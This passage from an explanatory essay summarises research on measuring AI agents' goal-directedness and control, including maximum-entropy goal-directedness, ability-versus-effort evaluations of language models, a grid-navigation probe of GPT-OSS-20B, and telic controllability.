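Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random moves, with ten agents for each amount of training. Then they questioned the agents about goals of different depths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones:

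| Training moves | Mean error at depth 10 | At depth 50 | At depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training helped throughout, but asking about deeper goals helped little beyond depth 50. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had failed to learn, which more questions could not correct.

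No matter how much training the agents received, they failed completely at some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. This suggests that an average, such as C, may be informative enough in practice.

However, these agents already planned with an explicit model that they had learned from the random moves. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone. It doesn't test the more surprising part of the theorem, that an agent trained without any explicit model must have a model encoded in its policy.

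### Having a goal and being able to reach one

An agent may be able to reach many goals without pursuing any of them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure goal pursuit in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much our predictions improve when we assume the agent is trying to maximise a particular utility function.

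Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse observes where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To calculate its MEG, we first imagine a range of model mice that all want cheese but differ in how reliably they choose the better direction. At each level of success, the model mouse behaves as randomly as it can, so that we assume nothing about it except its goal. In this example, the probability that it takes a given action is proportional to

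e^(β × expected utility)

where β is the mouse's reliability. If β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and if β is very large, it always takes the better action. The model that best predicts the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its predictions beat a coin toss by 0.28 bits per decision (0.19 nats), so that is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has the highest possible score, 1 bit.

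A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function with β negative. Goal sensitivity, by contrast, would be negative for an agent that always did the opposite of what we asked. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give MEG a minus sign in such cases, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

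#### Where MEG and control part

MEG doesn't change if we multiply all the utilities by a constant, so a very small advantage can count as much as a large one. Suppose wind reduces the chance of landing on the intended platform to 26 per cent and leaves just under 25 per cent for each of the others. C* is then only 0.01. An agent that wants platform 1 and always aims at it still has a MEG of 2 bits, the same as in still air and the highest possible with four actions, even though its choice of action barely affects where it lands. If the wind grew slightly stronger and the choice of action stopped mattering, MEG would drop from 2 bits to zero.

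Suppose the agent that can use all four actions has no message to follow and picks a platform at random each time. No utility function over platforms predicts its jumps better than chance, so its MEG is zero. But its C is 0.45 when somebody gives it goals in the usual wind.

If the agent follows the messages, its MEG depends on whether the utility function includes them. The MEG is 2 bits with a utility of 1 for landing on the platform the message names. It is zero with utilities that depend only on the platform, because the tester names every platform equally often. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction in the utility function.

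The two measures also treat mistakes differently. Compare an agent that always aims correctly but slips 30 per cent of the time with an agent in still air that chooses the wrong action 30 per cent of the time. Both succeed at 70 per cent of their goals, so both have a C of 0.45. The first has a MEG of 2 bits. If the second agent's wrong choices are spread evenly, its MEG is 0.64 bits, because MEG depends on what the agent decides, not on where it lands. The share of available control also differs, at 1 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second.

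#### Testing MEG on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero.

They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent remained optimal, but its MEG for the true reward fell. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior, MEG stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the true reward.

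That search needs limits. If the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, then any agent that never acts at random has the highest possible score, since we can describe it as wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little. If the tester leaves out the variable the agent cares about, MEG can be much too low. Calculating it also requires running other policies in the environment, so a recording of the agent's behaviour isn't enough.

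### Ability and effort in language models

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and his colleagues later criticised it and other earlier work for not separating effort from ability. Suppose one mouse gets the cheese only 80 per cent of the time because it has a poor sense of smell, while another can always smell the cheese but gets it equally often because it doesn't always bother to follow the scent. Both mice have the same MEG.

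Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent with what it could have done if it had made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return given its abilities − random return)

Goal-directedness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1 for the mouse with a poor nose and (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for the half-hearted mouse. C/C* has the same form, but its ceiling is the best any agent could do in that environment. An agent can therefore have a goal-directedness of 1 while using very little of the control available in its environment.

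To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. This gave them the best return for a model that estimates heights that accurately.

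The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and all of them measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but carried on after measuring once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but models still fell short of their full abilities.

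The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which supports the view that goal-directedness is a lasting property of a model. But the calculation assumes that a model does its best on the separate parts. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. All eight models are now old, so the results are better evidence for the method than about current systems.

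#### Mistakes and mistaken beliefs

An agent may also miss its goal because it is wrong about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. On seven-by-seven grids, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent on fifteen-by-fifteen grids.

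Arghal and colleagues trained a second neural network to reconstruct the map from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but they usually put the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real map would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement must be chance, since there are only four possible moves. Editing the model's internal activity also had no reliable effect on its behaviour, so it isn't clear that the model acts on the reconstructed map.

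They found another kind of failure when they added a useless key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without a door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In a third set of grids, where the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key.

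A tester could detect this attraction with a table of goals if the key's square is one of them. The model would reach that square unusually often while pursuing other goals, so the entries in that square's column would be high. C alone wouldn't reveal the cause, because exact timing gives every row the same average no matter which squares the model reaches when it misses.

### The cost of changing goals

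A goal-conditioned agent can switch goals as soon as it receives a new message. Other agents must change their policy first, and they may be unable to make a large change. *Telic controllability*, from the Greek word for "end", is a test of whether limited policy changes are enough to switch goals.

The states in this account depend on the goal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of a walk to the park. If you only want to get there, all routes are equally good and belong to one *telic state*. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café form a separate state. In general, a telic state is a class of probability distributions over experiences that are equally good for the agent's goal. This is another way to handle the drinks machine's randomly coloured cups, since a customer who doesn't care about the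 colour need not include it in the state.

Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) formally define telic-controllability in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*. The agent starts with a default policy and changes it in a series of updates. The size of each update is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of experiences and the old one. A set of telic states is *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach each of them in a given number of updates, none larger than a fixed limit.

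Suppose an agent makes one jump and by default aims at each of the four platforms with equal probability. Changing this policy to always aim at platform 1 takes 2 bits. If the limit is 1 bit per update, a single update can raise the probability of aiming at platform 1 from 25 to about 81 per cent. With 70 per cent reliability, the agent then lands there 59 per cent of the time, so one update isn't enough to meet a goal of landing there at least 65 per cent of the time.

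Amir and colleagues propose an algorithm that deals with this by adding an intermediate state, which here could be landing on platform 1 at least half the time. The agent can reach that state with its first update and the original goal with its second.

Their example is an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish near position 2 and not near −2. They report that when the desired region moves to 2.5, the agent can't reach it from the default policy with one update of 1 bit per step until the algorithm adds an intermediate state. But their formulas don't seem to give this result, because they allow an agent that takes smaller steps and drifts slightly to the right to reach the new region with an update of about 0.46 bits per step. The example therefore illustrates the idea, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is needed.

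Telic controllability can distinguish agents that have the same C. For example, C is zero both for an agent that aims at random and for one that always aims at platform 1. The random agent can learn to aim at any single platform in two updates of 1 bit each, dropping two of its four actions in the first and one more in the second. The agent that always aims at platform 1 can't learn to aim at platform 2 through any number of limited updates, because the divergence from a policy that never takes an action to one that does is infinite.
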